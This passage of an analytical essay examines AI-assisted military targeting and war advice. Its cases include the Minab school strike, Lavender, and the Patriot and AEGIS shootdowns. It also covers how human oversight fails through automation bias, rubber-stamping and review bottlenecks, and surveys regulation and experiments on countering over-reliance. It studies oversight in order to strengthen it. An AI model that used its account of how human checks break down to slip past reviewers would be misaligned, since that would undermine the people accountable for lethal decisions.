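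All of these statements could be true, because software can put a site on a list and a commander can then approve it. A human's approval of the strike does not show how long anyone examined the entry or whether they saw the analyst's warning.

With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every minute and a half. This rate does not show how long people spent checking each target, because planners can prepare a list long before a war begins. But spending just twenty minutes on each would take at least 333 hours of work.

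Maven also leaves far fewer people to do that work, and so fewer who might notice that a building on the target list is a school. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, cite earlier research in which twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Twenty people working separately would need almost seventeen hours to spend twenty minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

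Bad data appears to have been the immediate fault in Minab, and it could have misled planners without AI too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because US databases did not show that the embassy had moved. The failure to act on the analyst's warning was an organisational fault. Over-reliance on Maven would be another if staff skipped checks they would otherwise have made. The unpublished inquiry is the most likely source of evidence on whether they did.

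### What the military changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

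Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's authoritative databases, so the same error can turn up in the next plan until a person fixes it. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared deadly mistakes from old or incorrect intelligence.

The new flags help an analyst who gets a warning about a doubtful building, but an analyst who gets no warning may assume that the software has checked the building and found nothing wrong. That assumption could lead to errors of omission like those in Skitka's flight simulation.

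### Many targets and no victory

The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the programme. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. Yet almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still used the Strait of Hormuz.

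Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. He said leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

If Feldstein is right, the leaders would have relied too much on Maven even if all its recommendations were accurate. They would have taken good advice about what their forces could hit as evidence that hitting it would win the war. O'Connor's article cannot establish that they thought this way, because it relies on former officials' judgement rather than records of the decision. Leaders can also make this mistake without AI, as Renic's example of Vietnam shows.

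### Lavender and the accepted rate of error

Israeli forces have used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published claims about Lavender from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The magazine found, in Keating's summary, that early in the war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that as much as 10 per cent of it was wrong.

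In a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

Kahn and colleagues think another claim in the early reporting, that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, is probably incorrect. They cite later work by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

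Suppose a program gives each of 10,000 people a score for how likely they are to be a combatant, and commanders choose the score above which someone counts as a target. A high threshold might produce a list of 500 people, 10 of them wrongly included. A lower one might produce a list of 2,000, with 200 wrongly included. By choosing the lower threshold, commanders would raise the share of errors from 2 to 10 per cent without any change to the program.

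According to *+972*, the people who approved Lavender's output over-relied on it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the main cause was an organisational rule, because commanders had decided how much uncertainty to accept. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who has accepted a 10 per cent error rate has less reason to give officers time to check the output. The army contradicts both by denying that an AI system identified the targets.

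Even if the 10 per cent figure is correct, it does not show that Lavender made targeting less accurate, because the error rate of Israeli analysts who identified targets without it is not public. A system with the same error rate as the analysts could still lead to many more wrongful deaths if it produced names much faster.

### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

The older cases involve air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot system with the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both have similar manual and automatic modes for identifying radar tracks and for firing.

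The two services used these options differently:

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by people |
| Staffing and training | Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
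| Fatal error | In 2003 Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people | In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people |
| The system's data | Wrong, and the operators trusted it | Right, and the crew acted against it |

#### The Patriot shootdowns

The Army used this default because operators have very little time to decide when a ballistic missile is approaching, and they had come to trust Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. But in 2003 coalition aircraft were also flying over Iraq. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had led to the shootdowns. It found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

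A rule that works against missiles can fail badly when most of the traffic is friendly. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, and that the software detects every missile and correctly classifies 99.8 per cent of the friendly aircraft. It will still raise two false alarms for every real one, so a crew that fires at every alarm will fire at its own side twice as often as at the enemy.

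In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. This over-reliance was an error of commission. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute it partly to the organisation, because the Army's guidance, its drills and the system's past success had all led operators to react fast and trust the machine. Blaming individual operators would leave later crews under the same influences.

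#### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the Vincennes had several reasons to expect an attack in July 1988. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down.

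Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study presents this as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct output. The CSET report, which shares an author with that study, is more cautious and suggests that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A crew that dismisses a correct reading may need more confidence in the system, while one that misreads it under stress may need a clearer display or another person to read it aloud.

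Either way, the crew under-relied on AEGIS, because they gave correct data too little weight. But calling this aversion assumes that they understood the data and chose to disregard it. They could have misread the data because they expected an attack, without distrusting the machine.

#### How much the comparison proves

Two services used similar automation very differently, which supports CSET's argument that organisations shape how people rely on machines. The comparison is much weaker evidence about which policy is safer, because the disasters took place fifteen years apart, in different kinds of fighting, and were too few to estimate an error rate for either service.

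To show that sailors learned to doubt their equipment, the CSET report quotes a training manual that the Navy issued in 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired. The manual warns that the electronic system for telling friend from foe may be malfunctioning, but this warning may reflect lessons from the disaster, so it cannot show what the crew had learned beforehand.

The same manual contains a rule that could cause a similar disaster. If time is short and an aircraft does not give the correct electronic response, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who knows the equipment might be faulty could still have to treat an airliner as hostile, so doubting a machine protects civilians only if the rules also allow people to wait.

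### The cases nobody hears about

The public learned of the Chinese ship months after the event, and only because four people spoke to journalists. Other near misses may have stayed secret. Even errors that pass through open courts can go uncorrected for a long time. The CSET report describes how a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices. Managers kept trusting the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

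Successes are also hard to count. When an analyst catches a chatbot's mistake before writing a report, journalists have nothing to investigate, and a commander who cancels a strike after a correct warning from Maven may never mention it. Patriot and AEGIS have both been in use for decades, but their routine operation gets far less attention than the shootdowns.

Counting scandals therefore cannot show how often errors occur. Suppose one military uses 10,000 AI-assisted reports in a year and another uses 1,000. Each has 20 seriously wrong reports, of which journalists discover one. The two would look equally reliable to the public, although the second makes such errors ten times as often.

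It is just as difficult to find out how often people err without AI. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against confident promises that AI makes strikes more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the military may also have changed its targets, its rules or the number of strikes during the same period.

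A better test would give two groups of analysts the same old target files, one group with Maven and one without, and count the schools each group approved as targets. If both groups approved the site in Minab, the software made little difference to that decision. If the group without Maven worked more slowly but looked for a recent photograph, the faster work with Maven may have led to the children's deaths.

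## Does human approval keep a decision human?

If the Pentagon's account of Maven is right, a commander approved the strike on the school in Minab. Governments still present human approval, or some looser form of human control, as a central safeguard against AI deciding when to use force. But the rules they have agreed on are narrower than this suggests, and few concern AI advice on whether to go to war.

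### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that help to assess visa applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

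Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. The duty to make people aware falls on the supplier, but the bias also depends on conditions in the organisation that uses the system. It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer was biased, because often nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Another reason for doubt is that Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

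The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. But a program built only to advise a cabinet on war is clearly outside the Act, while a new visa program bought in 2028 would be covered. The stated reason for excluding military systems is that public international law is "more appropriate" for them, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, but international law does not yet have an equivalent of Article 14.

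### Human judgement without approval of each attack

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, which may then select targets by itself. Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development and again before use. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described US policy in the directive's terms.

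In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, summarised the policy by saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, take this to mean that a person will make every lethal decision. But an officer can be responsible for a weapon without approving each attack, just as an officer who orders a minefield is responsible for it without choosing who steps on a mine.

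The US-led Political Declaration on military AI is voluntary, and 51 countries had signed it by November 2023. Erskine and Miller object that it treats military AI as a matter of weapons and tells states to follow the law on how to fight. The rules on when a state may start fighting are separate and are set out in the UN Charter.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group has been drafting rules. The provisional draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also take steps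 against automation bias.

The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". Maven is outside this definition if a commander approves each target. The clause on automation bias would therefore not apply to the people who approve a program's recommendations all day.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross supported a later draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted further limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus that carries soldiers one day may carry civilians the next, and a weapon that attacks it on old information could kill them. Similarly, US databases still listed the Minab school as a military site. But the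 proposed restriction would not have protected the school from a strike that a commander had approved.

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye recorded its view that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

In November the member states met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

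The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but any one state can block such rules under the consensus rule.

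### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022.

Two years later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower because it may not cover a small strike, even one that could start a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

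Under either version, a person only has to be "involved". The planned boarding of the Chinese ship would have met that standard, because an analyst wrote the report and officers prepared the operation. In September 2026 the United States also proposed that the two countries notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Such a warning might have helped during the ship episode, but only after someone had noticed the mistake.

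### Why the rules miss advice on going to war

Most of these rules apply to weapons or to the authority to launch them. If a chatbot persuades a cabinet that a neighbouring country is about to attack, and the cabinet orders a pre-emptive attack, people have still made every decision that the rules require humans to make.

Erskine and Miller call this a regulatory blind spot and suggest several reasons. Software that writes assessments looks less dangerous than a weapon, and the same software has ordinary civilian uses. Governments discuss war in secret and are unlikely to accept outside limits on those discussions. Leaders' direct use of such advice is still partly a prediction, so the issue is easy to put off.

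In September 2024, 61 states supported a voluntary "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. It lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and it mentions the UN Charter. That December, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and the secretary-general published a report on the replies in June 2025. None of these steps gives governments guidance on how to respond when a machine forecasts an attack.

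### The case against relying on approval

Extending the present rules to cabinets would help only if human approval works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that people generally cannot notice and correct an algorithm's errors as these policies require. While the AI Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned, in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that a human in the loop is not always a workable way to correct a system and can give it more autonomy than its designers intended.

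Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies partly support Green, but doctors improved on the AI in three of the seven, so the claim that people cannot do the task is too strong. Policymakers who require review without testing the reviewers are assuming that those reviewers will perform like the doctors in those three studies.

Green also objects that human oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate. Suppose a program is wrong 12 per cent of the time, and a government would never let it decide by itself. The government adds a reviewer who catches one in six of the errors and never rejects a right answer, so the final decisions are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The government can now truthfully say that a person approves every decision, which may end a debate about whether to use the program at all.

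Approval also affects who gets the blame. In a paper first circulated in 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

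The analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship could easily end up in this position, although other people supplied the chatbot or allowed its use. Disciplining only the analyst would leave the next one with the same tools and still no common standard for checking the tools' output.

Leaders can also escape responsibility by blaming the machine. Erskine and Miller worry that people who think of AI as almost human will treat it as able to bear responsibility. The Geneva draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" at any stage of a weapon's life, from design to use. That wording could cover the people who bought the system, chose its settings or decided how many staff would check it. A commander who allows twenty seconds for a check that takes twenty minutes is more responsible than the officer who follows that schedule.

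### When people hold up a fast system

Hill and Gerras think human approval may make fast military systems worse. They compare the reviewer to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides the ones she can't wrap in her hat and blouse. Her supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past her and orders the belt to go faster.

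Suppose a system recommends 60 targets an hour and an officer needs 90 seconds to examine each one. The officer can examine only 40 an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After two hours, a new recommendation waits an hour before the officer looks at it, and by then the target may have moved.

Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise in three ways:

- They may approve recommendations in bundles. If each target is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are unrelated, 64 per cent of bundles of fifty will contain at least one wrong target.
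- They may accept whatever the system recommends. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval", although Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that decisions took only seconds.
- They may change the settings without permission, for example by letting the software handle more decisions automatically or by hiding details to make each case quicker to read.

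In a tightly interdependent system, such shortcuts can cause failures elsewhere, and the commander may still believe that people are checking every target. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI making lethal decisions without people is "probably inevitable". They suggest that a machine designed to take account of human risk might choose more compassionately than a person with a machine adviser. They cite research finding that people saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. That finding is a reason to worry about AI advice, but it isn't evidence that a machine alone would treat enemies or civilians better.

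Their argument about bottlenecks is persuasive for missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, but weaker for planned strikes. Another officer they quote said that Lavender always had "another 36,000" targets waiting. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 12,000 hours, or fifteen working days for a hundred officers. An army could choose to wait that long or to strike fewer targets.

Hill and Gerras also do not compare the accuracy of people, machines, and people working with machines. They show how a person could make a fast system perform worse, but without that interference the system might still choose the wrong targets more quickly.

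### What a human veto can do

One reason to require human approval is accountability. A parliament can question a minister about a war, and voters can remove the government that started it. Neither can hold a program to account in this way, so even a cabinet that forecasts worse than its software has a reason to keep the decision. But the minister must be able to explain the choice, because parliament has little to examine if the only explanation is that the program recommended it.

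Approval also creates a chance to refuse. Keating suggests that when people picture a human in the loop, they think of someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to alert his superiors. He believed, correctly, that the alarm was false, because the system had reported only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

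If a system can attack only with a person's approval, the person can prevent attacks but cannot add any. Compared with letting the same system act alone, requiring approval will lead to fewer wrongful attacks but more failures to attack when the system was right to recommend attacking.

Suppose a system recommends 100 attacks, of which 90 are justified and 10 are not. A reviewer stops two of the unjustified attacks and five of the justified ones. Most of the reviewer's rejections are wrong, but they still improve the outcome if a wrongful attack is more than two and a half times as bad as a missed one. Most people would say it is when the decision is whether to start a war or launch a nuclear weapon. A ship's crew with a missile approaching might reasonably think the opposite, because wrongly rejecting a warning could kill everyone on board.

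A reviewer who stops some unjustified attacks can still fail to reduce the harm. If having a reviewer makes commanders feel safe enough to use the system twice as much, it will recommend 20 unjustified attacks instead of 10. The reviewer will stop four and let 16 through, which is six more than would have gone ahead at the old rate without a reviewer.

The second-key argument also does not apply to every kind of AI advice. It compares a machine that needs approval with one that acts alone, but a cabinet that takes advice from a machine would otherwise have decided without it. A false warning can lead the cabinet to order an attack that nobody was considering. For example, nobody was likely to board the Chinese ship until a chatbot misidentified its cargo.

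### Four conditions for a real choice

Petrov could refuse because he had a reason to doubt the alarm and was in a position to act on it. A reviewer generally needs time, information, competence and the power to say no. Each can be checked:

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Time | Can the reviewer take as long as a proper check needs, or postpone the decision? |
| Information | Can the reviewer see evidence from outside the system and find out what it left out? |
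| Competence | In trials with known answers, does the reviewer stop enough wrong recommendations to justify the right ones they reject? |
| Power | Does a refusal stop the action, and can the reviewer refuse without risking more than they would by approving? |

Article 14 covers parts of the last three, since it requires overseers to be able to understand the system, interpret its output and override it. It does not mention time, although overseers need enough time to oversee a system "effectively".

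A reviewer has to meet all four conditions at once. Suppose a program makes 100 wrong recommendations. The reviewer has time to examine half of them, and the evidence that would expose the error is available in half of those. If the reviewer recognises the error in 80 per cent of the remaining cases and feels able to refuse in 80 per cent of those, they stop 16 of the 100. Perfect training would raise this only to 20, while enough time to examine every recommendation would raise it to 32. An organisation that responds to each scandal with more training may therefore be working on the wrong condition.

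How long a person needs depends on what they have to check. Petrov had only minutes, but he could count five missiles instantly. Finding out whether a building has become a school may take an hour and require a recent photograph.

### A target approved in twenty seconds

Suppose an officer has twenty seconds to approve a building that a program has identified as an enemy headquarters. The officer has too little time, and this undermines the other conditions. Even with ten years' experience, they cannot properly study the recent photograph in the file. They may have the formal power to refuse, but with hundreds of targets waiting, they would soon have to explain the delay.

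The officer might still catch an obvious mistake, such as coordinates in the wrong country. For less obvious mistakes, their approval adds almost nothing, and the program's output determines the decision.

People still shaped that decision, but earlier. A commander chose the program, the score at which a building counts as a target, and the number of officers who would check the results. The commander may have had weeks to decide, and could have tested the program on old cases or refused to use it. The four conditions are therefore better applied to the commander's choice than to the officer's click, and the commander should answer for the errors that choice made likely.

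The same is true when an enemy leaves no time. A Patriot crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, but the Army had far longer to decide whether automatic engagement should be the default in skies full of friendly aircraft. The Geneva draft's limits on the area, duration and number of attacks address such earlier decisions, but only for autonomous weapons.

### A cabinet decision taken over three days

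Suppose a program estimates a 70 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will attack, and a cabinet has three days to decide whether to strike first. Three days is enough to question analysts, call allies and speak to the neighbour. But the deadline may also come from the program's prediction of when the attack would begin, in which case the cabinet has to check the deadline before accepting that it has only three days.

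The information the cabinet receives is a more serious problem. If every ministry uses the same program, the cabinet will hear the same forecast several times, and ministers cannot see what the program filtered out unless somebody retrieves it.

Ministers can judge some parts of the question, such as what the country should fight for and how many deaths it would accept. They probably cannot judge whether the right figure is 70 or 20 per cent, and there are too few past wars to test either them or the program on. Specialists should check that figure, and they have to meet the four conditions themselves.

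The cabinet has full power to refuse the strike, since no superior can overrule it. But refusing carries more political risk than striking. If ministers ignore the warning and the neighbour attacks, everyone will know that the program was right. If they strike a neighbour that never planned to attack, they can say that they prevented a war, and it may be impossible to prove them wrong. A government that worries about blame may therefore act on a forecast it doubts.

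On paper the cabinet does much better than the officer, mainly because it has time to correct the other failures. It can ask where the 70 per cent figure came from, order a separate assessment or delay the strike. But if it spends the three days discussing only how to carry out the strike, it will have checked the forecast as little as the officer checked the building.

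## How can human oversight of AI-informed foreign policy be organised?

A cabinet with three days to check a forecast also needs people who know which facts to check and who can delay the decision while they check them. A government has to arrange this before the forecast arrives. Experiments give some evidence of what helps, though most involved doctors or people recruited online, not diplomats.

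### What reduces over-reliance in experiments

#### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time suggested a replacement. In some versions of the task, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they saw these only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking.

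When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. With cognitive forcing, these figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People without AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

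Forcing did not raise overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without it. It probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, they answered 67 per cent of those questions correctly with forcing and 72 per cent without it. The protection against wrong advice mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. People who trusted the AI more and liked the design more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a ministry should not choose its software by asking staff which version they prefer.

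Professionals respond similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent.

On findings that experts seldom dispute, the radiologists who recorded their own judgement first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96). Those gaps could be due to chance. A clearer result is that the eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 first judgements, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Recording first took no extra time and made the radiologists more independent of the AI. That independence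 is useful only where the person's own judgement is worth protecting.

Forcing measures can also fail entirely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three of them did not reduce bias from AI advice among 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions.

A recorded judgement is more informative if it includes how sure the person is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave 206 first answers that differed from an AI's. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch, even after the analysis controlled for whether each answer was right. People should also be free to write "I don't know". In an experiment with 863 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice reduced the rate at which people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points and their accuracy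 by 17 points. When people had something at stake, the loss of accuracy fell to 11 points, but AI advice suppressed "I don't know" just as much.

#### Explanations, sources and warnings

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. So a link to the radio report about fuel would probably help the embassy's crisis desk more than a paragraph arguing that the airport will stay open.

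*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a chatbot's advice with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in pictures. They gave their own answer first. For the logic questions, these were the results when the advice differed from that answer:

| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
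|---|---|---|
| An answer and an explanation only | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| The reasoning, with the answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and hidden answers protected people from wrong advice, but people also rejected more right advice, though that could be due to chance. The drop was clear in the estimation task, where the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent when they had to do the last sum themselves. The reminder did best on the logic questions but did not reliably help people tell good estimates from bad ones, and staff who see it every day may stop reading it.

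A general warning can have little effect while the AI is still giving advice. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of light and dark cells with a simulated AI that misled them on one type of sample. On that type, people who had read a warning made errors 32 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent of the time for those who had not read one. In the second phase, when the AI no longer gave advice, the error rates were 15 per cent with the warning and 24 per cent without it.

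A warning about a particular answer may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on how three other models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But because the errors were planted, there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Errors that models make on their own tend to coincide, so in ordinary use the light would more often be green for a wrong recommendation.

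#### Training and accountability

Training in AI does not prevent over-reliance by itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 85 per cent, while those who received errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent. They were free to ignore the chatbot, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

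Professional experience partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 80 per cent when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

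According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), accountability made no significant difference in the early cockpit study, but a later one by Skitka's team found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission if they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable only for a tracking task did not have this effect. By the same logic, if a ministry holds desk officers accountable only for meeting deadlines, they may deliver their notes on time without checking them.

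#### Software that questions or contradicts

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two kinds of software for people who defer to a machine despite contrary evidence in front of them. A Reflection Machine prompts the user only with questions, such as what else could explain the program's rating and what the rating may leave out. A "defeater" displays evidence against a recommendation or flags weak data behind it. In the embassy case, it might show the fuel report next to the 15 per cent forecast.

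Neither is suitable for decisions that people must make in seconds. Staff could also start answering the questions without thinking, and too many defeaters would overload them or lead them to ignore the display. Defeaters also offer no protection when the relevant evidence is missing from the database.

### An arrangement in eight steps

These results support using several modest checks rather than one strong one. The table lists possible checks in the order a decision passes through an office. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

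| Step | Purpose | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort decisions by stakes and reversibility | Put the most effort where a mistake does lasting harm | Senior staff time | Almost everything lands in the lowest class |
| 2. Label claims that came from AI, with their sources | Let readers see which claims rest on software | Slower drafting and cluttered pages | Labels disappear when another office rewrites the text |
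| 3. Record a human assessment before anyone sees the AI's | Preserve a view that the AI has not shaped | Duplicate work, and more right advice rejected | Assessments are blank, copied or dated afterwards |
| 4. Confirm key facts from a source the AI did not use | Catch errors that everyone with the same data would share | Delay, and a risk of revealing the inquiry | The "confirmation" traces back to the original report |
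| 5. Assign someone to argue against the recommendation | Bring out missing options and evidence | An able official's time | Colleagues can predict the speech and never change the plan |
| 6. Name who may refuse and who must hear about it | Make refusal possible in practice | Some right recommendations blocked | Nobody refuses, or those who do lose influence |
| 7. Set a minimum time for review | Stop the queue from setting the pace | Missed opportunities | Every review ends exactly at the minimum |
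| 8. Keep a record | Allow others to find and learn from errors | Storage, and a risk of leaks | Entries appear only after the outcome is known |

Several of the steps draw on recommendations from a project at the Australian National University. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects the advice of more than twenty researchers, who discussed early versions with Australian officials. The advice is based on expert judgement about resort-to-force decisions, not on trials.

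#### Sorting and labelling

An office can sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it within days. Hotel bookings for embassy staff need only spot checks. Sending their families home is expensive but reversible, so it might require a human assessment and one confirmed fact. Boarding a foreign ship or attacking a neighbour should go through all eight steps.

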